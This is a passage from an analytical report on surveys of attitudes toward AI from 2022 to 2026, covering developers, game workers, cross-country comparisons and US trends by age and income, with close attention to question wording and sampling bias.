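| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% |

In 2026 it dropped the word "accuracy", added agents to the question and offered these answers:

| Answers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
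| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four answers, and more than half of it comes from people who trust AI when they can easily verify the output. A developer who checks every line because AI often makes mistakes could honestly choose that answer, and might have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. The first two answers, which don't limit trust to easily checked output or low-risk work, add up to 23%. Using that total would make trust appear to have fallen by ten points since 2025, but neither total measures a trend.

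The most and least trusting answers are the closest to comparable. Few developers gave the most trusting answer in either year (3.1% trusted AI "highly" in 2025, and 6.6% trusted it even for important decisions in 2026). In 2025, 19.6% highly distrusted it, while in 2026, 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks. Both differences suggest that trust rose, but the wording differs too much to calculate by how much. Almost no respondents in 2026 were non-users, which would also have reduced distrust.

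The starting figure is also unclear. The 2025 results add up to 33%, not 31%, and Stack Overflow reported 29% in a blog post that year. The company later wrote in a review of the surveys that the neutral answer was new in 2025, but CIO Dive reported in 2023 that nearly a third of respondents neither trusted nor distrusted AI-generated code.

The apparent collapse of trust in 2025, like the fall in favorable opinion, may reflect a change in who answered the question. The share of respondents who trusted AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and the share who distrusted it rose from 30% to 46%. But only AI users answered in 2024, while non-users made up about 21.5% of the 2025 sample. If users' views had not changed and every non-user distrusted AI, the 2025 survey would have found 34% trusting, 21% neutral and 45% distrusting, close to the actual 33%, 22% and 46%.

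Some non-users probably did not distrust AI. If a third of them were neutral, distrust among users would have risen to 40%, so some users may well have become more skeptical. But the share of users who trusted AI could have fallen by ten points only if many non-users also trusted it. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so researchers could check whether users' opinions changed by comparing only users in each year. The 2026 answers would still not be comparable with the earlier ones.

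Many people who use AI often still doubt its accuracy. In a survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users said lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI.

### Who answers the survey

Respondents to Stack Overflow's Developer Survey choose to take part, and the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) also asked respondents to share the survey wherever they could.

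AI may be changing who sees the invitation to the Stack Overflow survey. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting, perhaps because AI answers their questions, are probably missing from the survey. The number of responses has fallen by about two-thirds since 2023.

Many respondents also leave questions unanswered. In the 2026 survey, 14,428 of the 30,903 respondents (47%) gave an opinion of AI tools, compared with 68% in 2025. The rest skipped the question or had already stopped answering. Because the respondents were volunteers and so many did not answer, a two-point rise could easily come from a change in who remained. In a random sample of 14,428 people, the margin of error would be less than one point, and a two-point rise would be meaningful.

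Stack Overflow also has commercial interests in the subject. It promotes its site as a source of answers checked by people, which gives it a reason to emphasize distrust of AI. But it has partnerships with Google Cloud and OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow survey reveals growing gen AI usage among developers* (2024).

### Trusting the code and approving of AI

A developer who distrusts AI may think that it writes faulty code or that it will damage the profession. As with the early tweets about ChatGPT, either opinion is a poor predictor of the other.

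In October 2026, two days after Stack Overflow announced its results, *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) reported growing distrust of how AI may affect developers' jobs. That finding is compatible with a rise in trust in AI's output.

In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 30% of AI users distrusted the accuracy of the output, but only 12% considered AI a threat to their current job and 68% did not. When asked which ethical issues mattered most to them, 79% chose the spread of false information and 34% chose job replacement. Like the AI experts in Pew's survey that year, many developers worried more about AI's effect on information than on employment.

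By 2026, developers' opinion of AI in general was clearly worse than their opinion of AI as a working tool. In Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey run from July to September, 4,866 of the 5,463 developers rated their "overall opinion regarding AI" on a nine-point scale. Of these, 50% were positive, 11% neutral and 39% negative. (The accompanying text gives 49% positive and 42% negative, which does not match the published counts.) The net score was about +10, compared with +41 for AI tools at work in Stack Overflow's survey the same summer.

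The two surveys reached different volunteers, so the wording may not explain the whole 30-point difference. But we would expect such a difference if some developers found AI useful at work and disliked it for other reasons.

The State of Devs description of opinion as "heavily polarised" seems too strong, because 35% of respondents chose neutral or one of the answers next to it, and fewer than 10% chose either extreme.

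About 26% of respondents thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Among those who answered a question about their recent mental state, 60% felt increasingly cynical about their work or industry. People with nothing to report may have skipped that question, which would inflate the percentage. Neither question mentioned AI, and layoffs or poor management could also explain the answers.

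### Game developers

People who make video games judge AI much more harshly. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an industry event, surveys them each year. The table uses the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of GDC's *State of the Game Industry* report.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at work | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| Positive impact on the industry | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| Mixed impact | 57% | 51% | 30% |
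| Negative impact | 18% | 30% | 52% |

The net score in GDC's survey fell from +3 in 2024 to −45 in 2026. Some of the drop between 2024 and 2025 may come from a change in wording, since GDC asked in 2024 what impact generative AI *will* have and in 2025 what impact it *is having*. GDC redesigned the survey in 2026 to include more investors, marketers and other staff, and it warns that comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

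But the new respondents probably did not cause the rise in negative answers. Executives and people in business operations were more favorable than average, with 19% calling the impact positive. The most negative groups were visual and technical artists (64%), designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). A 22-point rise in one year is hard to dismiss, even though these respondents are volunteers too.

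Most game programmers thought generative AI was bad for their industry, even though they do much the same kind of work as many of Stack Overflow's respondents. The difference in questions probably explains much of the contrast between the surveys, because a programmer can welcome help with code and still object to AI-generated art in the finished game.

Game workers who use AI mainly use it for background tasks. In 2026, 81% of them used it for research or brainstorming and 47% for help with code, but only 19% used it to make images or other game assets and 5% for features that players see.

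Game developers' objections are partly ethical. In 2025 they cited the theft of intellectual property, energy use and the quality of AI-generated material, much as illustrators on Twitter had objected to the training of image generators on their work. Layoffs alone do not seem to explain the hostility. The 11% of 2025 respondents who had lost a job in the previous year were no more likely than others to have concerns about generative AI. In 2026, GDC asked people affected by layoffs what reasons their companies had given, and only 6% mentioned automation or AI.

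GDC concluded in 2026 that game workers appear to like generative AI less the more they know about it, but it did not measure their knowledge. The differences between jobs suggest the opposite, since business staff used AI most (58%) and were among the most favorable. However, people who use AI don't necessarily approve of it. One senior artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

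## Differences between countries, 2022 to 2026

Americans, like game developers, often use AI without approving of it. Online survey respondents in India, China and Nigeria use AI more than Americans do and trust it far more. Part of this difference seems real, but part comes from who answers online surveys in poorer countries.

AI use is now common in most surveyed countries. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. Opinions of AI vary more across countries than use does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several international surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic and North America and Europe as more skeptical.

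### Use and trust in 47 countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They recruited at least 1,000 people in each country from online panels and tried to match the adult population by age, gender and region. The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the study.

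The researchers asked people how often they intentionally used AI tools, which excludes AI that works unnoticed, such as in an email filter. To measure trust, they randomly assigned each person to judge AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care or AI in hiring. The questions included how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information about themselves with it.

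| Country | Use AI at least every few months | Willing to trust AI | University graduates in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 92% | 79% | 78% |
| India | 92% | 76% | 87% |
| China | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Brazil | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| South Korea | 61% | 44% | 73% |
| United States | 53% | 41% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| Germany | 51% | 32% | 31% |
| Japan | 50% | 28% | 57% |

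People generally trusted AI more in countries where AI use was higher. In China, more than 80% of respondents felt at least moderately optimistic and excited about AI, while 43% felt worried. In Japan, 37% felt excited and 70% worried.

American use of AI was below the 47-country average of 66% in this survey, although the United States is sometimes described as a country of heavy users who worry. But the share of American employees who used AI at work rose from 37% in late 2022 to 66% in late 2024, the largest increase among the 17 countries the team surveyed in both years. By 2026 most American adults used AI in a given month, though use had probably risen elsewhere too.

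### Rising worry after 2022

Across those 17 countries, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from 49% just before ChatGPT's release to 62% two years later, while the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Worry increased in 15 of the countries, so the jump in American concern in 2023 was part of a wider change. Ipsos, which has run an international survey every year since 2022, also reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since. China was an exception, as its average worry score fell from 2.6 to 2.4 on a five-point scale.

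In the Netherlands, the share of people worried about AI rose by at least 21 percentage points, although Dubèl and colleagues found that Dutch opinion of ChatGPT improved slightly during 2023. People can apparently come to like a chatbot more while growing more anxious about AI in general.

Gillespie and colleagues' own country figures don't fit very well with their suggestion that people became less willing to rely on AI because they had learned its limits from experience. If experience were the main cause, we would expect willingness to fall more where use grew more. But in Japan, the share of employees using AI at work barely changed (49% to 51%), while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%, one of the largest drops in the study. In the United States, where use at work grew most, willingness fell by only the average amount.

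### A less enthusiastic picture from Pew

Pew Research Center's international survey includes people who may never go online. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and 5,023 Americans who answered the question about feelings. Between January and April 2025, interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries and visited them in ten, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. Pew used random panels in Australia and the United States.

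Pew asked its usual question about the increased use of AI in daily life. It also asked how much people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | No answer | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 61% | 16% | 1% | 55% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 36% | 24% | 20% | 46% |
| Germany | 17% | 53% | 29% | 1% | 70% |
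| India | 16% | 39% | 19% | 26% | 89% |
| Japan | 16% | 55% | 28% | 1% | 41% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 49% | 32% | 5% | 74% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 46% | 39% | 2% | 57% |
| United States | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% | 44% |
| Brazil | 10% | 37% | 48% | 5% | 36% |

The net score was positive only in Israel (+8) and South Korea (+6). It was −3 in India, −12 in Germany, −18 in Indonesia, −26 in the United Kingdom and −40 in the United States. On Pew's measure, too, Americans were unusually worried, but Indians showed little enthusiasm. They were about as likely as Germans to be mainly excited, whereas in the Melbourne study they were more than twice as likely to be willing to trust AI.

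Pew's middle answer cannot explain this, because Germans could choose it too. But trust differs from excitement, and a person who would not rely on an AI system's advice may still not mind its spread. Japan ranked second to last of 47 countries on trust, yet only 28% of Japanese adults told Pew they were mainly concerned.

Pew's results for Indonesia, the only Southeast Asian country in its survey, partly support Stanford HAI's description of the region. Three-quarters of Indonesians trusted their country to regulate AI, but those mainly concerned about AI outnumbered those mainly excited by more than two to one.

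### Who answers online surveys

Pew also asked how much people had heard or read about AI, and the answers show how unusual the Indian online panel was. Among Indian adults in Pew's survey, 46% had heard at least a little about AI, 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. In the online panel, interviewed a few months earlier, 92% used AI at least every few months. Even if every Indian adult who had heard of AI used it, the share of users would have been about half the panel's, and counting everyone who gave no answer as a user would raise it only to 65%.

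The Nigerian figures are also hard to reconcile, because only 61% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, while 92% of the online panel used it. The United States figures are easy to reconcile, because 95% of adults had heard at least a little about AI and 53% of the online panel used it.

Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies had too many graduates, and that those in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population. People over 65 made up 10% of the Chinese sample instead of the 17% they should have. The researchers therefore repeated their comparisons holding age and education constant, and the differences between countries remained.

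This check is of limited help because only about 8% of the Indian sample, roughly 80 people, had no education beyond secondary school. All of them had internet access and had joined a survey panel, so they can't tell us much about the hundreds of millions of Indians with similar schooling who have neither gone online nor joined a panel.

In India and Nigeria, the online panels come closer to measuring early adopters than the mainstream public. They are useful for learning what graduates with internet access in Delhi or Lagos think, but comparing them with the whole adult population of Germany is misleading. China is harder to judge because Pew did not survey it. Comparisons among the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea are safer because most adults there are online.

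Pew's results are weak in a different way, because they include opinions from people who had heard nothing about AI. In Indonesia, 43% of adults were in this group, but only 5% of adults declined to say how they felt about AI, so at least 38% gave an opinion on something the interviewer had just described to them. "Equally concerned and excited" is a natural answer in that position, and it may mean little more than "I don't know."

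### Are users more favorable within each country?

Pew's closest measures to AI use are how often people go online and how much they have heard about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in many countries, people who were online almost constantly were less likely to be mainly concerned about AI than people who were online less often. The gap was especially wide in Greece, where 20% of the first group and 52% of the second were mainly concerned. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

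Age probably explains some of these gaps. Younger people spend more time online, and 18% of Greeks under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over. Poushter and colleagues also note that in several countries people who went online less often were less likely to answer the question.

The Melbourne study found a correlation of 0.48 between how often people used AI and how much they trusted it. This figure seems to combine respondents from all 47 countries, and some of it must come from differences between countries, because Indians and Nigerians scored high on both measures. The correlation within a typical country may well be weaker. The correlation also does not show whether use leads to trust.

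The pattern within countries does not hold between them. Across Pew's 25 countries, people were, if anything, more likely to be mainly concerned where a larger share had heard a lot about AI. The correlation between the two shares, calculated from the published percentages, is +0.36, but with so few countries this could be chance. Awareness was highest in rich countries, where people had other reasons to worry and fewer left the question unanswered.

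### Agreeable answers and guarded ones

Differences in how people answer surveys also affect the results. In some countries, people are more inclined to agree with any statement they are given, or to choose the ends of a scale. This would make them seem more hopeful when the question is about benefits and more fearful when it is about risks.

The Melbourne figures allow a rough test because the researchers asked about both benefits and risks. On five-point scales, Indians gave AI's benefits an average of 4.0 and its risks 3.4, while Americans gave 3.1 and 3.4. A habit of agreeing should raise both averages, so it can't easily explain why Indians rated benefits well above risks and Americans rated them slightly below. The Chinese averages, 3.7 and 3.1, show the same gap as the Indian ones. A habit of agreeing is a more plausible explanation for Colombia, where people rated both benefits (3.9)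 and risks (3.8) highly.

People may also be reluctant to criticize a technology that their government promotes. According to the study, the emerging economies with the most consistently positive results are India, Nigeria, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. In the last four, criticizing the government can be dangerous. Online surveys have no interviewer, but respondents may still doubt that their answers are private.

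Such caution should most affect answers to questions about the state. Chinese respondents rated the adequacy of current AI laws at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 among Americans. But Indians (5.3) and Nigerians (5.2) gave similar ratings, and they can criticize their governments more freely. Caution could therefore inflate the Chinese figures without being the main reason for the pattern across emerging economies.

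### Growth, government and earlier technologies

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the national differences may arise because new technology matters more to the development of emerging economies, where AI can fill gaps such as a shortage of doctors. Of respondents with experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, 84% in emerging economies had experienced or observed better outcomes for people, compared with 64% in advanced ones. But the respondents were mostly connected and educated people, who stand to gain first, so their experience may not be typical.

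Pew's results fit the economic explanation poorly. Brazil, a middle-income country, was almost as concerned as the United States, while South Korea, a rich one, was the least concerned of the 25 countries. The categories "emerging" and "advanced" also reflect how rich countries are rather than how fast they are growing. Hungary is classed as emerging, but only half of its respondents used AI regularly, about the same as in Germany. A proper test would compare opinion with each country's recent growth.

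The evidence that trust in government matters is stronger. In the Melbourne team's statistical model, confidence in AI laws and in the organizations that develop and use AI predicted trust in AI better than knowledge, expected benefits or concern about risks did. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people mainly concerned about AI tended to be lower where more people trusted their own country to regulate it. The correlation, again calculated from the published figures, is −0.51, or about −0.4 without India, where trust was highest.

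There are clear exceptions. In Pew's survey, Australians were among the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI (49%), though 65% trusted their country to regulate it. Only 41% of Japanese adults trusted theirs, yet few were mainly concerned. Nigerians were more likely to trust the United States or China to regulate AI (79% each) than their own country (46%). This also casts doubt on the high ratings that Nigeria's online panel gave the country's AI laws.

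Poushter and colleagues found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust in regulation could make people more enthusiastic, but people who see little danger in AI may also think it is easy to regulate. Trust also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months into a Republican presidency, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats, counting people who leaned toward each party.

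The third explanation is that people judge AI by what earlier technologies did for them. Someone who got a first bank account through a mobile phone might expect more from AI than someone who mainly associates recent technology with social media and lost privacy. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Testing it would require asking the same people how earlier technologies changed their lives and what they expect from AI.

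A simple version of the idea also does not easily explain the difference between South Korea and Japan, which both built much of their prosperity on electronics. In the Melbourne study, 75% of South Korean respondents felt excited about AI in 2024, up from 57% two years earlier, while 37% of Japanese respondents did.

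## More use and worse opinions in the United States, 2025 to summer 2026

Americans also took up AI quickly, but unlike South Koreans, they did not become more excited about it. By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and several polls over the next few months found that opinions of AI had worsened from a year earlier. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, and their opinions worsened sharply.

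### The growth of use

In February 2026, 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 33% in August 2024. The real growth may have been larger, because Pew asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user under the first wording but probably not under the second. About half of the users in 2026, or 24% of all adults, used a chatbot at least once a day.

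Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes a question, worded the same way since 2022, about how often people think they interact with AI. The share answering at least once a day was 41% in December 2022, 34% in February 2024, 46% in June 2025 and 51% in February 2026.

Concern and reported contact with AI rose at different times, which does not fit a simple link between the two. Concern rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023, yet fewer people reported daily contact with AI in February 2024 than before that rise. Reported contact then rose by 17 points in two years, while overall concern hardly changed. However, people can only report contact they notice, and their idea of what counts as AI may have changed after 2022.

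In February 2026, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. More expected a positive effect on them personally (23%), and fewer expected a negative one (31%). In 2024, 35% expected a negative effect, but Pew had asked about the United States rather than society, so the five-point difference may come from the wording.

Many of the same people found chatbots useful. Of all adults, 30% thought using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought it hurt. Almost the same shares thought it helped or hurt how informed they were. But 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure.

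### Which opinions worsened

Only questions repeated with the same wording can show whether opinion changed. The table gives the main ones. Pew Research Center's figures on concern and jobs come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Opinion | Pollster | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | 50% (2025) | 52% |
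| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac | 54% (2025) | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (2025) | 70% |
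| I can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac | 22% (2025) | 21% |

All three pollsters found that more people expected AI to lead to job losses. Their results differ on how much opinion of AI as a whole worsened. Pew found a two-point rise in concern, which could easily be chance, but Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in the share expecting harm, which is too large to be easily explained by chance.

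Some of the rise Quinnipiac found in the share expecting more harm than good came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion about AI's effect on their daily lives fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, a drop that could be chance. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked people how excited and how concerned they were about AI shortly before asking whether it would do more good or harm. In April 2025 it had not asked about concern first. People who have just said they are concerned may be more likely to predict harm.

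The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Gallup found that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion therefore worsened from 2025 to 2026 but was no worse than in 2023. Gallup also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped from 31% to 27% from 2025 to 2026 but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

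Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 results on medicine can't be compared because the wording changed. In 2025, 59% of adults thought AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". In 2026, 43% thought so for "health care", a phrase that may bring to mind insurers and hospital bills as well as new drugs.

In a poll of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, NBC News (2026) also found more negative feelings about AI (46%) than positive ones (26%), a net score of −20. AI's score was between those of the immigration enforcement agency ICE (−18) and the Democratic Party (−22). In the same poll, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse. NBC News published no earlier results for either question, so the poll cannot show whether opinions got worse.

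NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked adults in August and November 2025 whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). The share answering "better" was 37% both times, and the share answering "worse" rose from 51% to 54%, which could be chance. If opinion on Quinnipiac's question moved the same way, most of the decline came before August 2025 or after November. Use also changed little between those two months. The share of people who never used AI in their personal lives had fallen from 51% to 42% between April and August.

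Trust in AI's information hardly changed in Quinnipiac's polls, even though many more people expected harm. Declining trust in its answers therefore does not seem to explain why Americans' opinions of AI worsened. However, the share of employed adults who were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

### Larger changes among people who had been favorable

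In Quinnipiac's detailed results, opinion worsened most in several groups that had been relatively favorable. The table gives the share of each group that expects AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

| Group | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $50,000 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 55% | +18 |
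| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% | +11 |
| Blue-collar workers | 54% | 59% | +5 |
| White-collar workers | 36% | 50% | +14 |
| No four-year degree | 48% | 58% | +10 |
| Four-year degree | 36% | 51% | +15 |
| Know hardly anything about AI | 51% | 61% | +10 |
| Know a great deal about AI | 31% | 54% | +23 |

People who said they knew a great deal about AI are the closest group in this table to early adopters. In April 2025, 58% of them expected good from AI and 31% expected harm. Eleven months later, 40% expected good and 54% expected harm. Each poll included only about 190 of them, so either figure could be off by seven points or more, but the 23-point rise in the share expecting harm is too large to be chance.

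Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so this does not mean that knowledgeable people had all changed their minds. Some of those who called themselves knowledgeable in 2026 may have learned about AI from news about layoffs or data centers, whereas many in 2025 may have learned about it by trying it. The results do suggest that the views of better-off and better-informed people were moving closer to those of the gloomier majority.

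Groups that began with fewer negative answers also had more people who could switch to one, but that explains only part of the pattern. Among households earning under $50,000, 41% had not expected harm in 2025, and the share expecting it rose by one point. Among those earning $100,000 to $200,000, 63% had not expected harm, and the share that did rose by 18 points.

In 2026, 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers may have become more negative about AI because of what they saw it do at work, or because they were hearing more about its effect on office jobs. Researchers would need to follow the same workers over time to choose between these explanations.

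### Adults under 30

Young adults once resembled enthusiastic early adopters. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the smallest share of any age group, and 25% were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, 55% were more concerned and 11% were more excited.

The table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center.

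| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

Overall concern held steady after 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The shift in the older group was mostly to the mixed answer, and excitement did not rise.

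Gallup's figures are consistent with this. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults were already becoming more negative in 2025, when the public as a whole was still more favorable than in 2023. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of all adults, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen from about 42% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, then risen to 37% in 2026.

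Quinnipiac's results are hard to reconcile with Pew's, even allowing for the different questions they asked. Among Generation Z, which Quinnipiac defines as adults born in 1997 or later, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 42% to 55%. But it rose slightly more among people born between 1965 and 1980, from 42% to 57%. Many of those people belong to the age group in which Pew found concern falling.

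Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, compared use and opinion in Pew's February survey.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
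| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |

Adults aged 30 to 49 were about as likely as adults under 30 to use chatbots daily, but they were less negative about AI's effect on society and on themselves. Frequency of use therefore can't explain the difference in their opinions.

Some of the difference between the youngest and oldest adults comes from older adults being unsure more often. Of those aged 65 and over, 21% were unsure about AI's effect on society and 29% about its effect on themselves, compared with 8% and 12% of adults under 30. Among people who expected either a positive or a negative effect on themselves, the two groups were almost equally positive, at 35% of the youngest and 38% of the oldest. For the effect on society, the gap remains, with 23% of the youngest and 30% of the oldest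 positive.

Whether young adults are "the most negative" also depends on the question. They were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, but people aged 65 and over were slightly more likely to be mainly concerned. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 35% of Generation Z were "very concerned" about AI, close to the 38% of all adults. In all three pollsters' results, young adults stood out because they started out more favorable to AI than the public and lost that difference within about two years.

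Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found the same change among people aged 14 to 29. The survey covered 1,572 people in February and March 2026 and repeated questions from the year before. The share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful from 27% to 18%. Anger rose from 22% to 31%, while anxiety barely changed, at 42%.

Just over half of these young people used AI at least weekly, compared with 47% a year earlier (Gallup, 2025), a difference Gallup considers too small to be meaningful. Excitement also fell by 18 points among daily users, so the decline did not come only from people who avoid AI. The Walton Family Foundation (2026), which helped pay for the survey, described Generation Z as "once seen as AI's early adopters".

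### Why did young adults become more negative?

Researchers and journalists have offered several explanations, but none of these surveys tested them directly. Testing them would require following the same young people over time and checking, for example, whether those who became worried about work also became more hostile to AI.

The most common explanation is the threat to jobs. Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that anger was rising because AI threatens entry-level work. He pointed out that the oldest members of Generation Z, who are the most likely to be looking for work, were the angriest. But the adults in the survey used AI less than the schoolchildren, and non-users were much angrier than users, so the age pattern may partly reflect how much each group uses AI.

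Young adults' expectations about jobs worsened over the same period as opinions of AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year, and Quinnipiac found a rise from 61% to 81% among Generation Z.

In the first two surveys, however, young adults had only caught up with older ones. In Pew's 2026 survey, 74% of people aged 30 to 49 also expected fewer jobs, yet they had been less negative about AI's effect on society. The same prediction may matter more to someone who has not yet started a career. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 42% of Generation Z thought AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials.

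Young people who already had jobs were less worried about losing them to AI. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 26% of employed members of Generation Z were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of employed millennials. These figures exclude people who can't find work, who may be the most affected if companies are hiring fewer beginners.

Education is another possible cause. In Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, 80% thought AI was likely to make learning harder. The question encouraged that answer by describing AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster". Although more of the younger respondents were still at school, a smaller share of them than of the older respondents called this outcome very likely.

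Growing worry about AI's effect on thinking does not explain the fall in excitement very well either. In 2026, 42% of these young people thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully, but Gallup found no significant change from 2025. Disappointment with the tools may be part of the explanation, since the share who agreed that AI could help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who agreed that it could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%.

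Young adults also have more doubts about AI's effect on creativity. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of adults under 30 thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought chatbots hurt it. Among people aged 30 to 49, the figures were 27% and 14%. Among chatbot users alone, about 30% of the younger group and 23% of the older group said chatbots hurt their creativity. Opinions on productivity and relationships varied much less with age, so young adults were not more negative on every question. Pew has published only one result for the creativity question, so it is unclear whether these doubts are new.

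Some young people may resent having to use AI, like the artist in Ukraine who told the Game Developers Conference that they would lose their job if they refused. In Gallup's survey, 52% of schoolchildren thought they would need AI skills for further study, up from 47% a year earlier. These surveys did not ask about pressure to use AI, and students can expect to need a skill without feeling forced to use it.

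The figures on work are little evidence that young employees are under unusual pressure. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work tasks, about the same as the 43% of those aged 30 to 49. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 21% of employed members of Generation Z used AI to help them do their jobs, compared with 37% of millennials.

In Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), Hrynowski also suggested that many young people may distrust AI because they grew up as evidence of harm from social media was emerging. This explanation resembles the argument that people judge AI by what earlier technologies did for them, and it is just as untested. It also does not obviously explain why young adults were among the least concerned about AI as late as 2024, when warnings about social media were already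 common.

### Democrats, Republicans and independents

In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe found that Democrats were more likely than other Americans to support developing AI. By 2026 Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to use AI, but also more worried about it.

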